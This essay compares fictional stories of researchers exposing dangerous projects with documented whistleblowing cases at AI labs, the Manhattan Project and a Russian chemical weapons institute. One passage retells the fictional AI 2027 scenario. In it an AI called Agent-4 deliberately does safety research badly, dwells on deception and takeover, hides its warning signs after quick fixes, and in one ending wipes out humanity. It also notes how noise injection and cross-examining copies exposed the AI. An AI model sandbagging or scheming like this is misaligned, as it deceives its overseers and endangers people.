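# Whistleblowing researchers in corporate and government technology projects: the fictional story and the documented cases

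## What counts as whistleblowing, and why is dangerous technology a hard case?

A whistleblower is a current or former insider who discloses wrongdoing or danger in an organisation to someone who may be able to act on it. Films and novels repeatedly tell the story of a young researcher on an admired technology project who finds a hidden danger, gets proof, faces threats and exposes the project to the world. Do real warnings about dangerous technology unfold that way?

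Enough cases are documented to compare the stories with real events. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, assembled 30 cases from 15 industries, dating from 1978 to 2020. Researchers were already relating the stories to real events decades earlier. Near and Miceli (1985), in *Organizational Dissidence*, opened with an employee who tells the press that managers refuse to fix flaws in a nuclear plant, and noted that films had recently dramatised such cases from real incidents. They wrote that the American public was split over these cases, with some people attributing the complaint to sour grapes, some dismissing the flaws as technicalities, and some wanting an investigation. Near and Miceli (1996), in *Whistle-Blowing*, were still trying to separate myth from reality about whether whistleblowers are crackpots and whether most of them suffer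 for speaking up.

### The definition, part by part

Researchers most often use the definition from Near and Miceli's 1985 article, which describes whistleblowing as the disclosure by former or current members of an organisation of "illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices" under their employer's control to people or organisations "that may be able to effect action".

A whistleblower is a current or former insider who lacks the authority to stop the practice they report. A journalist who uncovers the same facts is therefore not a whistleblower, and neither is a chief executive who cancels a dangerous product. The definition includes insiders whose jobs require them to report, such as internal auditors, because colleagues may still press them to keep quiet.

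The word "illegitimate", which Near and Miceli take from the sociologist Max Weber, extends the definition well beyond crime. An organisation's act is legitimate when its members and the surrounding society accept that the organisation has the authority to do it. That acceptance can change. Some firms once required employees to buy the firm's products, but the practice lost its legitimacy when employees refused to accept the rule. Under so wide a definition, the whistleblower is the first to judge whether an act is illegitimate, and Near and Miceli concede that illegitimacy is in the eye of the beholder. They exclude an employee who merely dislikes a decision that the organisation is entitled to make and suggests a better one.

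Scholars disagree most about who must receive a report for it to count as whistleblowing. Jubb (1999), in *Whistleblowing*, argues for a narrow definition, a dissenting act of public accusation that necessarily involves disloyalty to the organisation. This excludes a complaint to the company's own ethics office. Ethical Systems' *Internal Reporting* likewise uses a separate term, "internal reporting", for concerns raised inside the organisation. Near and Miceli include both internal and external reports, because the employee challenges the organisation's authority either way. Their broader definition is more useful for following a case from start to finish, because the two kinds of report are so often stages of the same case. Near and Miceli cite an earlier set of case studies in which the great majority of corporate whistleblowers considered themselves very loyal. They reported internally,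 were rebuffed and punished, and only then went to a regulator, a legislature or the press.

### Its near relatives

People who worry about a project have other things they can do, and news reports tend to call all of them whistleblowing.

The most common case is the internal objection, in which an engineer argues in a meeting that a launch should wait. *Whistleblowers and Organizational Protesters* (De Maria, 2008) distinguishes whistleblowing from protesting and points out that either can happen inside or outside an organisation. The engineer is protesting if everyone in the room already knows the facts and the dispute is about what to do. If she shows the board a test result that her manager has kept from it, she has made an internal report. In practice, one often turns into the other within a week.

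Resigning with a public warning combines what the economist Albert Hirschman called "exit" and "voice", while leaving quietly is only exit. Whether the warning counts as whistleblowing depends on its content. "The company hid a failed test" discloses a practice, while "the company is reckless" is an opinion, though an insider's. Departing staff who have signed confidentiality agreements may be able to give only an opinion.

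Open letters are usually protest rather than whistleblowing. In April 2026, hundreds of AI researchers at Google sought a change in policy by signing a letter that urged their chief executive to refuse classified military work, according to Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026). A definition reproduced in *Blowing Whistles on Transnational Social Media* would exclude most such letters because it requires the release of non-public information.

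An anonymous leak, by contrast, discloses non-public information and may include nothing else. It is whistleblowing if the material shows wrongdoing, so a leak of next year's product plans does not count. Near and Miceli count anonymous whistleblowers but warn that anonymity may affect how much others believe them. Fasterling and Lewis note in *Leaks, Legislation and Freedom of Speech* that the law rarely protects public-interest leaking and often prohibits it. They think insiders leak anyway partly because official channels do not work well enough.

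Finally, an employee can refuse to work on the project, which resembles conscientious objection. The employee avoids taking part but does not inform the public. Staff can also object collectively. Fortune (2026) reported that employees at Google DeepMind's London office sought union recognition in May 2026. They demanded, among other things, the return of a company commitment dating from a 2018 staff uproar over Project Maven, a Pentagon AI programme.

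### How an organisation keeps insiders quiet

Near and Miceli write that, instead of fixing the problem, an organisation may buy the whistleblower's compliance, cut them off from colleagues, attack their credibility, or punish them as an example to others. Contracts and pay can also discourage people from speaking up in the first place.

A non-disclosure agreement forbids an employee to share the organisation's confidential information. Nearly every technology company can legitimately use one to stop staff from taking designs to a competitor, but broad wording can seem to restrict reports to regulators as well. In 2024 insiders complained that OpenAI's agreements seemed to require staff to get permission before taking a concern to a regulator, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, though OpenAI insisted that it had never barred such reports.

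A non-disparagement clause goes further and forbids criticism of the organisation, even when that criticism rests entirely on public facts. In November 2026 the Washington Post revealed a protest at Google DeepMind's London lab against such a clause, which many staff had signed as a condition of employment. Google told the Post that it does not plan to enforce the clause after people leave, according to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026) adds that new hires will no longer face the clause, but existing contracts will stay as they are. One employee responded to the point about enforcement by saying that "the reason is to basically intimidate people", a remark from the Post's reporting quoted in Wilkins (2026), *Google Staffers Say They're Being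 Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*.

That employee has a point, and lawyers make it too. Bullock and Arnold (2025) write in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* that a court might well refuse to enforce a broad agreement against a genuine whistleblower. But the employee has to decide whether to speak before any court rules, and the prospect of a lawsuit from a very rich company can be enough to keep them silent. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook, made the complaint more bluntly in a London lecture: "The technology industry has learned to buy silence by contract" (reported by the Guardian and quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Meta Whistleblower Wynn-Williams on UK NDA Ban*, 2026).

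Money can also discourage researchers from speaking out. Technology companies pay them partly in shares that vest, or become their property in instalments over several years. Researchers who leave early or are dismissed normally forfeit any shares that have not vested. (OpenAI's exit agreements in 2024 applied even to shares that had already vested.) The prospect of this loss can deter employees without anyone threatening them, because they can work out for themselves how much they would lose.

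When a project belongs to a government, secrecy law replaces the contract. Officials classify information to restrict it to people with clearance, and an insider who reveals it risks prison, not just a lawsuit. Even philosophers who defend such disclosures treat them as a serious step. In *The Ethics of Government Whistleblowing*, Delmas (2015) calls them "political vigilantism", which can be justified if the discloser shows suitable restraint and exposes something the public ought to know.

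Whistleblowers also risk their careers. Boot (2022), in *Whistleblowing, ethics of*, observes that organisations often demote, bully or fire them. In a specialised field with few employers, someone dismissed by one may struggle to be hired by the others. Mousicos (2026), in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*, reports a 2026 survey of AI workers by Movchan, a marketing agency. Among those who had kept quiet about a concern, 42% cited fear of an industry blacklist and 40% cited fear of losing equity. A marketing agency's survey is weak evidence for exact percentages, but both fears are to be expected given the field's pay and size.

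Retaliation is also hard to prove. An employer who wants to get rid of a critic can usually find a pretext, and the critic must then show that the stated reason is false. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) argues that this difficulty also serves as a warning to the remaining employees.

Near and Miceli expected the people who speak up anyway to be those who depend less on the employer because they have other job offers, support at home, or a profession whose norms back them. They also predicted that younger employees, who have invested less of their lives in the organisation, would report more often than older ones, which gives some theoretical support for the fictional researcher's youth. But they made an exception for juniors with high ambitions inside the firm, whom a displeased manager can easily hold back, and a gifted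 young scientist on a famous project seems to fit that description.

### Why dangerous technology is a hard case

Near and Miceli proposed that whistleblowing is more likely when observers can verify what happened, see it as clearly wrong, know where to complain, and consider the matter serious or recurring. A clerk who finds forged invoices meets all of these conditions, but someone worried about a powerful new technology may be sure only that the matter is serious.

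Dangerous technology is a hard case partly because a project may be dangerous without breaking any law. Bullock and Arnold illustrate this with an invented case. An AI company's routine safety test reveals that its new model, with a little manipulation, will plan and carry out cyberattacks that could cripple critical infrastructure. Under pressure from competitors, the company releases the model with safeguards that its own staff think are easy to get around, and publicly misdescribes the test results. A creative prosecutor might find a charge after a disaster, but before one, it is highly uncertain whether the company has broken the law. An employee who confidentially reported the results to a government agency could therefore lose her job and have no claim under a statute that covers only reports of law-breaking.

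Law tends to lag behind new technology. Bullock and Arnold give the example of Napster, the music-sharing service that started in 1999. By the time the courts had settled whether it was legal, successors with slightly different designs had appeared, and the US Supreme Court did not rule on those until 2005. Such a delay is much less tolerable when the technology could kill people.

The gap matters because a whistleblower may not be legally protected. The employee in the example is plainly a whistleblower under the 1985 definition, which includes "immoral or illegitimate" practices, but she may not have made a protected disclosure, one for which the law forbids punishment. Staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind objected in a 2024 open letter that ordinary protections centre on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. *The California Report on Frontier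 AI Policy* (2025) suggested that lawmakers consider covering a broader range of conduct. Some newer statutes now also protect warnings of certain serious dangers.

The evidence can also be hard to disclose, since it may be a trade secret, classified, or hazardous. Suppose a company sells software that screens orders for synthetic DNA, so that nobody can buy the pieces of a dangerous virus, and an employee discovers that some orders for those pieces get through. Her best proof is the list of sequences the software misses, which would show a malicious buyer what to order. The list is also company property, and if the software has a military customer, it may be a state secret too. Publishing it would create the danger she wanted to prevent, but if she says only that the screening has a hole in it, the company can deny it.

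*Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that whistleblowing deserves more attention because AI systems are opaque and trade-secret and copyright law may shield them, leaving outsiders few other ways to examine them. But companies also have a real interest in secrecy. Bullock and Arnold accept that too broad a law would let a disgruntled employee hand technical secrets to a competitor with impunity.

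A partial solution is to separate the warning from the proof. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which covers how states could check one another's compliance with AI rules, suggests that both sides agree in advance on what whistleblowers may pass on. Whistleblowers could give a high-level description of a suspected violation and leads for an investigator, but could send out models, data or code only through technology that keeps the material confidential. This seems sensible, and it would let the DNA employee speak. But it works only if somebody with the power to inspect is ready to follow the lead, and it excludes the copied file that is so often central to the fictional plot.

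The hardest problem is that the harm may be only probable. Imagine an engineer who concludes from fault logs that the software of a driverless train has a 2% chance each year of causing a serious collision. Her managers put the chance at one in ten thousand. The trains run for five years without a collision. If her figure is correct, the chance of this is 0.98⁵, or about 90%. If the managers are correct, it is 99.95%. Both sides should expect five years without a collision, so the record barely helps to show who is right, although nearly everyone will think the engineer raised a false alarm. If the company listens and repairs the software, there will be no collision to show that she was right.

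Warnings about AI often have this form. In a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, cited by Fortune (2026), the typical machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. The figure was 10% when the question was specifically about losing control of advanced systems. Nobody can confirm such an estimate before the event. Managers who reject it may also be acting in good faith. Near and Miceli note that in disputes over legitimacy generally, one side may be applying different decision rules or have information that the other lacks.

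A warning that its recipient cannot check may well lead nowhere, even if it is safe to give, and this can affect whether people speak up at all. Near and Miceli cite a 1981 survey of US federal employees in which about 80% named the prospect of getting results as one of the two things that would matter most to them in deciding whether to report, while about 40% named protection from retaliation.

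Whistleblower laws commonly protect people who turn out to be wrong, as long as their belief was reasonable. The test is whether someone with the same knowledge and training could have drawn the same conclusion from what the whistleblower knew at the time. The train engineer, with her fault logs and her calculation, would have a good case for meeting that test even if the true risk turned out to be the managers' one in ten thousand. A colleague who only had a bad feeling about the software would not. A statute may also require that the danger be concrete, so even a well-argued fear does not always qualify. Bullock and Arnold think a federal bill for AI workers, which protects reports of "substantial and specific" dangers, would probably leave out "highly speculative future harms". That puts the engineer in a better position than a researcher worried about a system that nobody has built yet.

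## What story does fiction tell about the young researcher who exposes a project?

The fictional arc, the recurring plot about a young researcher and a dangerous project, has seven steps:

1. A gifted newcomer joins an admired project.
2. The newcomer discovers, alone, that the project hides a harm.
3. A trusted mentor turns out to be part of it.
4. The newcomer gets hold of decisive proof.
5. The people in charge threaten the newcomer.
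6. The newcomer reveals everything in one public act.
7. Events prove the newcomer right, and the project falls.

The thriller *Antitrust* (2001) goes through all seven. Several other works that look like the same story leave steps out or reverse them.

### Young recruits

The hero of *Antitrust*, Milo Hoffman, is a Stanford graduate who leaves his friends' start-up to write software for NURV, a company run by the charming Gary Winston. Winston keeps giving him excellent code for a new worldwide media network and refuses to say where it comes from. Then someone murders Hoffman's best friend, another programmer, and Hoffman discovers that NURV watches programmers around the world, steals their work and kills them. He plans to hijack the network and broadcast his accusations on it. The colleague helping him is secretly Winston's accomplice, but his other allies get the evidence out another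 way, and the FBI arrests Winston.

The script has to rule out Hoffman's other options to make that broadcast necessary. He cannot take his evidence to a prosecutor or a newspaper because NURV has infiltrated the Justice Department and most of the mainstream media, although the FBI, which is part of the Justice Department, still arrives at the end. The harm is also so clear that nobody at NURV could argue that the murders were an acceptable risk or that Hoffman had misread the data.

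*Real Genius* (1985) is a comedy with a similar outline. Professor Jerry Hathaway recruits a brilliant teenager, Mitch Taylor, to build a powerful laser with an older student, Chris Knight. Hathaway is secretly working for the CIA, which wants a weapon that can assassinate people from space. The students learn what their laser could do only after it works, from a former student who had a breakdown when he learned that his own inventions were killing people. Hathaway threatens to deny Chris his degree earlier in the film, but he does so because the laser is late, not as retaliation.

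The students report Hathaway's plan internally, to the dean, and externally, to a congressman. They also sneak onto an Air Force bomber and help to reprogram the laser, so that during the test it fires at Hathaway's house and fills it with popcorn while the dean and the congressman watch. This is strong proof, but it is also sabotage, and a real student who tried it would need criminal defence more than whistleblower protection.

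Dave Eggers's novel *The Circle* (2013) reverses this plot. Mae Holland, a recent graduate, joins the customer service department of a powerful internet company that sells tiny cameras people can wear all day. She becomes its most famous convert. While demonstrating a program that can find anyone within minutes, she uses it on a former boyfriend who wants to be left alone, and he drives off a bridge as a billion people watch. The would-be whistleblower is one of the company's three founders, who has lost control of his invention and asks Mae to help him stop it. She pretends to agree, then informs on him to the other two, who have him silenced.

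Here the senior figure has moral objections and the newcomer is complicit. The whole world watches the harm happen and most people seem to like the product, so a leaked document would not help much.

The 2017 film keeps most of the plot but replaces the ending. Mae and the dissident founder expose the private emails of the two other company leaders, and she invites both men, on stage, to live as publicly as she does. When someone cuts the power, the audience lights her with their phones. Mae is still arguing for total transparency, so the scene only resembles the arc's public act. Exposing the bosses has not restored anyone else's privacy, and in the last scene she paddles her kayak untroubled by the drones overhead. Eggers's sequel, *The Every* (2021), makes Mae the chief executive and introduces a recruit who takes a job there intending to destroy the company from inside, without needing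 to discover anything first.

### Older employees

The protagonist is not always young. Dr Thomas Stockmann in Henrik Ibsen's play *An Enemy of the People* (1882) is a married man with children and the medical officer of a small town's new spa. He gets his proof in the first act, when a laboratory confirms that bacteria contaminate the water. The rest of the play is about how much the proof matters to the town. His brother, the mayor, tells him to withdraw his article and deal with the matter quietly. The newspaper editor, who had been eager to print it, backs out after considering what it would do to the local economy.

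Stockmann then calls a town meeting, the equivalent of Hoffman's broadcast. Instead of reading out his report on the water, he tells the townspeople that the majority is always stupid, and they declare him an enemy of the people. He loses his post, his landlord evicts the family, and his daughter loses her teaching job. His father-in-law, whose tannery causes most of the pollution, spends the family's inheritance on shares in the baths, so that Stockmann will ruin his own wife and children if he persists. Unvested shares help to keep technology staff quiet in a similar way. Stockmann refuses to give in and declares himself the strongest man in town because he can stand alone, though he has persuaded almost nobody that the water is polluted.

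*The China Syndrome* (1979) is closer to the order that Near and Miceli found in real cases, where the insider reports internally, is rebuffed and only then goes outside. Jack Godell is a shift supervisor at a nuclear plant near Los Angeles. After an emergency shutdown, he finds that a pump is leaking and that the X-rays meant to verify its welds are all copies of one picture. He takes this to the plant superintendent, who calls him paranoid and says new X-rays would cost $20 million. He then confronts an employee of the firm that built the plant and threatens to go to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The employee threatens him in return, and two others from the firm park outside his house. Godell agrees to send the X-rays to a public hearing, but someone runs the courier's car off the road and takes them.

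Godell resorts to force only at this point. He seizes the control room with a guard's gun and demands a live television interview. Technicians trigger another shutdown to distract him, and police shoot him dead minutes into the broadcast. The pump then fails, as he had feared it would, and a tearful colleague tells the cameras that Godell was not crazy. The film ends before anyone decides what to do about the plant.

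The nuclear industry called the film "sheer fiction". Twelve days after its release, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Engineers who had resigned from General Electric over reactor safety had advised the production, and the stuck gauge that misleads the operators early in the film comes from a real incident near Chicago in 1970. The accident showed that the film's concern about reactors was justified, but it was no evidence that an insider's warning would end in a siege. The critic John Simon, who admired most of the film, thought its melodramatic ending was false.

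### The leaked memo in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (2025), a forecast written as a month-by-month story about a fictional AI company called OpenBrain, also includes a whistleblower, but gives the unnamed person barely a sentence. The company retaliates before anyone has reported anything. In May 2027, as it tightens security, it sidelines or fires employees who sympathise with AI safety, for fear that they might blow the whistle.

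Agent-4, OpenBrain's newest AI system, may be working against its developers. An older AI system finds the first evidence. When it adds random noise to copies of Agent-4, they get better at some safety research, as if Agent-4 had been using part of its intelligence to do that research badly. Tools that examine its internal activity also suggest that it thinks about deception and AI takeover far more than its work requires. The human safety researchers circulate a memo and ask the company to stop using Agent-4 until they understand what is going on. The company's leaders are interested, but the evidence is circumstantial and a Chinese rival is only two months behind.

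In October someone leaks the memo to the New York Times, and the public hears of Agent-4 for the first time. Congress subpoenas executives and safety researchers, foreign leaders demand a pause, and the White House sets up a committee of officials and company managers to oversee OpenBrain. But the leak adds no new evidence. The committee listens to the worried researchers and their opponents, and has to vote while the evidence is still inconclusive.

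*AI 2027* then splits into two endings. In the first, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. The company applies quick fixes that make the warning signs disappear and continues to ignore the safety team's memos. By the end of 2030, Agent-4's successors have killed almost everyone.

In the other ending of *AI 2027*, public pressure and the members' own fears lead to a 6–4 vote to slow down. OpenBrain brings in several dozen outside researchers, who question isolated copies of Agent-4. The copies can no longer coordinate their answers, and their contradictions finally give the company enough evidence to shut the system down.

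So two changed votes would make the difference between human control and extinction. The story is a guess about an imaginary company and cannot show how a real leak would turn out, but it handles proof more realistically than *Antitrust* does. The leak creates pressure and puts the question before people with the power to act. Finding the decisive proof takes a team with full access to the system, and they find it only after the leak, so an insider could not have copied it onto a disk.

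### Why the plot keeps coming back

There are many films about whistleblowers, according to a volume on the subject published by H.W. Wilson. Its examples range from *Serpico* (1973) to *Citizenfour*, the 2014 documentary about Edward Snowden. Few of the central figures are young researchers. Serpico was a policeman, and Erin Brockovich, another of the volume's examples, was an outside investigator working for a law firm that sued a polluter.

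The story probably has its familiar shape partly because the real cases people remember, and screenwriters find first, are the ones that ended well. The podcast episode *Fate of Whistleblowers*, from Talking About Organizations, treats celebrated whistleblowers such as Mark Felt, who helped expose the Watergate scandal, as exceptions. Many others were ignored, harassed and defeated while the wrongdoers carried on.

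Adapters also change awkward stories to fit the arc. Ibsen's Stockmann compares ordinary people to mongrel dogs, but Arthur Miller cut the eugenics from his 1950 Broadway version and made Stockmann more of a democrat. The film of *The Circle* made Mae more sympathetic by having her expose her bosses.

Carl Elliott, a bioethicist who spoke out about a drug study at the University of Minnesota, rejects Hollywood narratives. Yet Undark (2024), reviewing his book on whistleblowers, found that he too subtly bends their stories towards justice. He seems to understand the temptation, writing that whistleblowers "need a story in which their sacrifice makes sense" because they can struggle to justify actions that achieved so little and through which they lost so much.

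Audiences may not insist on a happy ending. *Antitrust* grossed about $18 million on a budget of $30 million, while *The China Syndrome*, whose hero dies, grossed nearly $52 million on a budget of under $6 million. Two films are too few to settle the question, and Jane Fonda and a real nuclear accident also helped *The China Syndrome*.

There is also a practical reason. A film can show a forged X-ray or a laser hitting a house much more easily than a disagreement about a probability, like the one over the driverless train. The warnings that are hardest to judge in real life are therefore also the least likely to reach the screen.

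### How whistleblowers tell it themselves

The political scientist C. Fred Alford thinks the usual story is badly misleading. The publisher's description of his book *Whistleblowers* (2001) sums up that story as "high-minded individual fights soulless organization, is persecuted, yet triumphs in the end". Alford talked to whistleblowers and their families, lawyers and therapists, and attended whistleblowers' support groups. An earlier article, *Whistle-Blowers*, draws on intensive interviews with several dozen whistleblowers. He concluded that few had changed anything and even fewer had become heroes to anyone.

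Alford was most interested in how the whistleblowers talked. According to a review by Brian Martin, an Australian scholar of dissent, they went through the sequence of events over and over. Alford calls the results "narratives stuck in static time". He thinks they recite the sequence in place of a story with an ending and a meaning. To finish the story, they would have to accept that organisations run on power and that there is no justice to appeal to, and then their sacrifice would look pointless. Some escape into paranoia, in which everything has a meaning because it is part of a plot against them. Later vindication does not help whistleblowers much, because by then they have lost the beliefs that made them speak.

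One of his cases is Frank Whitbread, a chemist at a state environmental agency who told a state senator that the agency was failing to test well water near hazardous waste dumps. The agency fired him, and the civil service commission made it take him back. A film would end there, too early to show that his managers then gave him no work and an office that had been a janitor's closet.

Films often dwell on the moment of decision, but Alford reports in *Whistle-blower narratives* that most whistleblowers talk as if they never had a choice. They believed they could not have done otherwise, though they had not acted on impulse. According to Martin, most also told Alford that they would not do it again, which is hard to reconcile with having had no choice the first time. They may feel differently about the decision once they know its consequences.

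Alford's sample probably contains too many of the whistleblowers who suffered most, because people who attend support groups are more likely to need support. Martin also complains that Alford idealises whistleblowers in his own way by concentrating on the most moral and blameless. Alford leaves out people who spoke up without realising what would follow, people who stayed anonymous, people with dubious claims, and experienced people who knew how their organisation worked and prepared accordingly. His work is therefore useful for understanding how damaged whistleblowers make sense of their experience, but not for estimating how many whistleblowers end up damaged.

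Martin also objects that Alford writes only about the lone whistleblower against the powerful organisation, and so misses what a union, a campaign or a group of colleagues can do. An organisation can expel one person fairly easily, but a group is harder to remove. The same objection applies to the films. Of the fictional works, *Real Genius* comes closest to showing collective action.

The people who receive the warning also play little part in the arc. *Those who listen*, an article about outsiders who hear whistleblowers out, quotes the management scholar Alessia Contu's point that whistleblowing "is never only about 'them', the whistleblowers". Journalists, lawyers, campaigners and colleagues decide whether a disclosure has any effect. In *Antitrust* the public only watches. Ibsen saw the problem much more clearly, since Stockmann's fate depends on an editor who listens and then changes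 his mind. *Cruel fairy tales*, a review of a book by the whistleblowing researcher Kate Kenny, likewise says that many real whistleblowers are ignored, and that revealing the facts, which is the climax of the fictional version, starts a struggle over what those facts mean.

### Do the stories change anything?

No published study seems to have tested whether any of these works makes an insider more likely to report a danger, or makes the public kinder to people who do. The anecdotes are suggestive at best. When a Berlin theatre company performed *An Enemy of the People* in Beijing in 2018, the audience reportedly sided with Stockmann and shouted criticism of the Chinese government, and the rest of the tour was cancelled. The episode suggests the play can give people who already have a grievance an occasion to voice it. *The China Syndrome* reached a large audience, but the Three Mile Island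 accident came so soon after its release that nobody could easily separate the film's effect on public opinion from the accident's.

An engineer who has watched Hoffman win may feel braver. But she may also conclude that she needs proof as good as his before she is entitled to speak, and keep quiet about a fault log that an inspector would have wanted to see.

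## What happened to scientists and officials who warned about secret government projects?

Most of the people an insider can lawfully talk to about a classified project work on it or oversee it, so they often already know about the danger and have accepted it. An insider who fails to persuade them can keep quiet, resign without giving the real reason, or tell outsiders and risk prison.

### The atomic bomb scientists

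Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build an atomic bomb, because he feared that Germany would build one first. Rotblat recalled in *Rotblat Account* that General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, remarked at a dinner at the Los Alamos laboratory in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, then American allies. Late that year Rotblat learned that the Germans had abandoned their bomb project, and he told James Chadwick, the head of the British delegation, that he wanted to leave.

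The intelligence chief at Los Alamos then showed Chadwick a thick dossier, according to which Rotblat planned to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. It gave dates for conversations that Rotblat could easily prove had never happened. The chief conceded that the dossier was worthless but still forbade Rotblat to tell anyone why he was leaving. The agreed story was that he was worried about his wife, who was in Poland. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve, and a box holding all his research notes and letters disappeared on the way.

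The project continued without Rotblat, and his reasons became public only when he wrote about them in 1985. His account may be slightly oversimplified. Wellerstein (2012), in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, relays biographer Andrew Brown's argument that Rotblat left partly because the British pushed him out. Rotblat had refused to take British nationality, and Groves did not want foreign scientists carrying secrets home after the war. Chadwick could calm a diplomatic quarrel over this by removing the non-Britons from his delegation. *Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive* (2013) also reports that Rotblat's papers contradict parts of his story. But he could have wanted to leave on principle while his superiors were glad to see him go.

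Other scientists stayed on the project and tried to influence how the bomb would be used. In June 1945 a committee at the project's Chicago laboratory, led by the Nobel laureate James Franck, wrote a secret report on how the United States should reveal the weapon. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) made a mainly strategic case. It argued that secrecy could protect the country for only a few years because the basic physics was common knowledge. An arms race would favour whoever attacked first, and the United States was especially exposed because so much of its industry and population was in a few large cities. Only an international agreement with real inspections could prevent such a race, and other countries would not trust a nation that had just used the bomb without warning.

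They therefore proposed to demonstrate the bomb first, in a desert or on a barren island, in front of representatives of the United Nations. If an agreement looked hopeless, they thought even a demonstration might be unwise, because it would start the arms race sooner. They guessed that other countries might need three or four years to overcome the American lead. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, about four years after Hiroshima, so their guess was quite accurate.

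Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June to give it to Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017), an aide falsely told him that Stimson was out of town, so he left it with an assistant. Arthur Compton, the director of the Chicago laboratory, attached a note objecting that the committee had ignored the lives the bomb would probably save. Nobody knows whether Stimson read the report itself, but his assistant George Harrison summarised its main arguments for him in a memo two weeks later, according to Burr's *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (2005).

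The government did consult scientists, but it chose them itself. Compton sat on a panel with J. Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence that advised the Interim Committee, the senior officials considering how to use the bomb. In *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1945), the panel acknowledged that their fellow scientists disagreed with one another but wrote that "we see no acceptable alternative to direct military use". They could think of no demonstration likely to end the war. The Interim Committee had already recommended an attack without warning at the start of June, and it confirmed that recommendation on 21 June.

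Leo Szilard, a member of Franck's committee, then tried to reach President Truman directly. Szilard (1945), in *A Petition to the President of the United States*, made the moral case more openly. He and his co-signers asked Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them, and even then to weigh the moral responsibilities before deciding. Szilard and 69 colleagues in Chicago signed the final version, dated 17 July 1945, the day after the first atomic test. Gest, in *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*, counted about 152 signers across three related petitions in the National Archives, including at least 67 at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where Gest had signed. At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer talked the physicist Edward Teller out of circulating Szilard's petition.

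Szilard's colleagues pressed him to use official channels, and he reluctantly gave the papers to Compton on 19 July. Compton passed them to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, who sent them to Groves on 25 July. They reached Stimson's office on 1 August, and Harrison put them in a secret file. On 6 August an American bomber destroyed Hiroshima. Szilard had asked that only the person authorised to open the president's mail open his envelope. Gest found the envelope in the archive, roughly torn open and with no mark of receipt.

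According to an official memo of May 1946, the petition was not forwarded because the proper authorities had already settled the question, the scientists had been able to express their views through the panel, and the president was abroad. The scientists had indeed been able to speak, but the panel had rejected the view that the petitioners wanted Truman to hear.

Nichols's covering letter misused a poll of the Chicago scientists in a similar way. In the poll, 15% favoured whatever military use would be most effective, and 46% favoured a military demonstration in Japan followed by a new chance to surrender. Nichols treated both groups as supporters of the existing plans, but the 46% wanted something quite different from an attack on a city without warning. In total, 72% of the scientists polled preferred a demonstration, either in Japan or in America.

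Groves was meanwhile looking for grounds to act against Szilard. On 4 July he wrote to ask Lord Cherwell, Churchill's science adviser, what Szilard had said at their meeting in 1943. *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard* reproduces the reply, in which Cherwell recalled that Szilard's security had been "good to the point of brusqueness". Officials later sorted the petition's signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and noted when many of them had left the project. Gene Dannen, who transcribed the petition, concludes that officials probably used these lists to retaliate, although the lists alone do not prove it.

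The scientists dissented internally, and their efforts were mostly protest rather than whistleblowing. They objected to a decision but revealed no hidden fact, because the people they addressed already knew about the bomb. The public did not know the bomb existed and heard nothing from the scientists until after it had exploded. Going to a newspaper would have alerted Japan and been a serious wartime crime.

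Their warnings did not change the decision, and Gest doubts that a last-minute petition could have. But Franck's committee became the core of the group that founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* later in 1945. Rabinowitch, who had drafted most of the committee's report, edited the magazine until he died in 1973. Rotblat helped found the Pugwash conferences on nuclear disarmament and won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

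### Vil Mirzayanov and the nerve agents

Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist, had worked for 27 years at Moscow's leading chemical weapons institute. He knew that it had developed a new class of nerve agents and had continued the work while Soviet and then Russian leaders promised to give such weapons up. His first public warning drew no reaction in the West, but his superiors noticed it, and he was among the first laid off when the institute cut staff in February 1992, according to the Los Angeles Times (1992). That September, he and another chemist, Lev Fyodorov, published a fuller account in the weekly *Moscow News*.

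Security agents arrested both men in October. The Moscow Times' *Scientists Arrested for Article* reports that several dozen agents came to Fyodorov's home at 7.30 a.m. and took items including two copies of the newspaper. They released Fyodorov the same day but held Mirzayanov in Lefortovo, the former KGB prison, for 11 days. He faced two to five years for disclosing state secrets.

Mirzayanov's disclosures may not have been illegal when he made them. According to *Post Soviet Sakharovs* (2016), the prime minister, Viktor Chernomyrdin, signed a secret decree in March 1993 that made them a crime retroactively, so Mirzayanov faced trial under a rule he could not have read. The case also undermined the government's denials. Officials in charge of Russia's chemical arsenal insisted that they had stopped developing new weapons, but Mirzayanov could have disclosed a secret only if the programme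 was real. Joshua Lederberg, the president of the New York Academy of Sciences, urged the Russians to drop the case because otherwise the world would have to conclude that Mirzayanov was telling the truth.

Mirzayanov's trial opened behind closed doors in January 1994. He refused to attend after the first session, calling the trial "a crime" against human rights and the new constitution, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Russian Whistle-Blower Calls Closed Trial ‘a Crime’* (1994). The authorities then jailed him again. In February the warden suddenly told him to pack, gave him 50 roubles for a Metro ticket and advised him not to come back, according to The Independent. Prosecutors soon dropped all the charges.

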